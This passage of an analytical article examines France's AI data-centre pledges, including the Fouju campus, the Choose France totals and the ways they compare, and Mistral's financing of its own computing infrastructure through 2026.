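Ten months after the announcement, the government had secured nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion, according to the business newspaper La Tribune, which Lahaye cites. On 13 January 2026 Le Hénanff told deputies that 75% of the twelve main projects had secured their sites. Two weeks later her ministry said that more than 75% of thirteen developers had secured a site or were in the process of doing so, and by then it was also counting pledges from Choose France. The €90 billion therefore probably refers to investors who had found somewhere to build. Permits, grid connections, construction and chips come afterwards. In May 2026 a working group that the government had set up, the Groupe de travail numérique sur l’électrification des usages (2026), still described the €109 billion as something to turn into reality.

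MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia plan to build the Emirati campus for €50 billion at Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* describes eleven buildings 20 metres high, 613 backup generators and a power consumption of about 850 megawatts. The first phase should open in 2028. The mayor expects the campus to bring in millions of euros a year for a municipality with a budget of €650,000. About a hundred people held a picnic in May to protest against the plans, and by October opponents had brought six legal challenges, writes the climate-strategy professor Xavier Blot in *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*. One deputy told the Assemblée nationale that homes, shops and factories would compete with the campus for power in hot and cold spells,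 repeating the warning that Piquard had taken from The Shift Project.

EY's *Etude d’impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2025) assumes that Brookfield, which promised to spend €20 billion by 2030, will by then have installed 400 of the 1,000 megawatts planned at Cambrai. Iliad's plans exceed its pledge. Its subsidiary Opcore intends to build a €4 billion data centre on the site of a former coal-fired power station at Montereau. When Lahaye wrote, the largest data centre in France was one that had opened in 2025 with 120 megawatts, a seventh of what Fouju is to consume.

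New pledges have meanwhile outpaced construction. Chang (2026) reports in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* that investors pledged more than €110 billion at Choose France in 2026, though officials and investors warned that the grid and slow permits could cause delays. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, gives €93 billion for the same event, of which up to €75 billion is to come from SoftBank, the Japanese group and Stargate partner. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reports that a further edition in November brought several more data-centre projects.

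These totals are hard to compare because they do not all seem to cover the same costs. Mensch told deputies that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion over five years, including chips. The Emirati pledge of €30 to 50 billion for a gigawatt fits his estimate. The 2026 pledges come to about €11 billion per gigawatt, a quarter of his estimate, so they probably cover land, buildings and power and leave the chips to future tenants. The sum of the two kinds of pledge is therefore a poor guide to how much computing France will get.

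### Mistral becomes a builder of data centres

When Piquard's article appeared, Mistral was a company of researchers who made models. Mensch and Lample had both entered the engineering school École polytechnique in 2011, and Lacroix came from the École normale supérieure. By December 2023 they had raised nearly €500 million, according to École polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023). The company raised another €600 million in 2024 at a valuation of almost €6 billion, according to Rojas's *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes* (2025). A data centre for "several billion" would have cost more than Mistral had raised in total. Piquard reported the figure, and Mistral's stated wish "d'assurer son indépendance" (to ensure its independence), without asking where the money would come from.

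Part of the money came from a new shareholder, ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing chips. In September 2025 it led a €1.7 billion round that almost doubled Mistral's valuation to €11.7 billion, according to École polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Another part was an $830 million bank loan, which paid for more than 13,000 Nvidia processors at Bruyères-le-Châtel, in the Essonne, according to *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* (2026). So Mistral got its data centre where it had said it would. But Microsoft rents the machines for its own European customers, which helps Mistral pay for them but is hard to reconcile with the talk of independence.

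Mistral raised another €3 billion in September 2026. It has committed €4 billion to data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe, and aims for 200 megawatts in 2027 and a gigawatt in 2030. According to the blog, the money is going into infrastructure more than research. Mistral rejected that reading the same day, and Mensch spoke of "moving faster in research, products, and infrastructure". He has a point, since the €4 billion covers several years and he had told deputies in May that Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026 alone. But the company now sells computing as well as models.

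Mensch argued for this before deputies on the basis of costs. He said a provider that runs its own chips at scale keeps a gross margin of about 50%, which can pay for training the next models. Electricity, in his account, is only about 10% of the total cost, so a country that supplies the power and lets foreign companies own the computers keeps a tenth of the value. This is an argument for buying from Mistral, and Mensch was asking for public orders at the time. It is also a serious objection to the February 2025 plan, whose two largest named investors were Emirati and Canadian.

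By his own estimate, though, 200 megawatts would cost about $10 billion, and a gigawatt would cost about fourteen times what Mistral raised in September. In November 2026, Macron called for a gigawatt of European computing capacity before the end of 2028, with part of Europe's capacity reserved for European companies, so that Mistral could "rester dans la compétition" (stay in the competition). Njeh (2026), in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*, puts the cost at about €50 billion over five years. Macron said he would defend the strategy in the negotiations over the European Union's budget.
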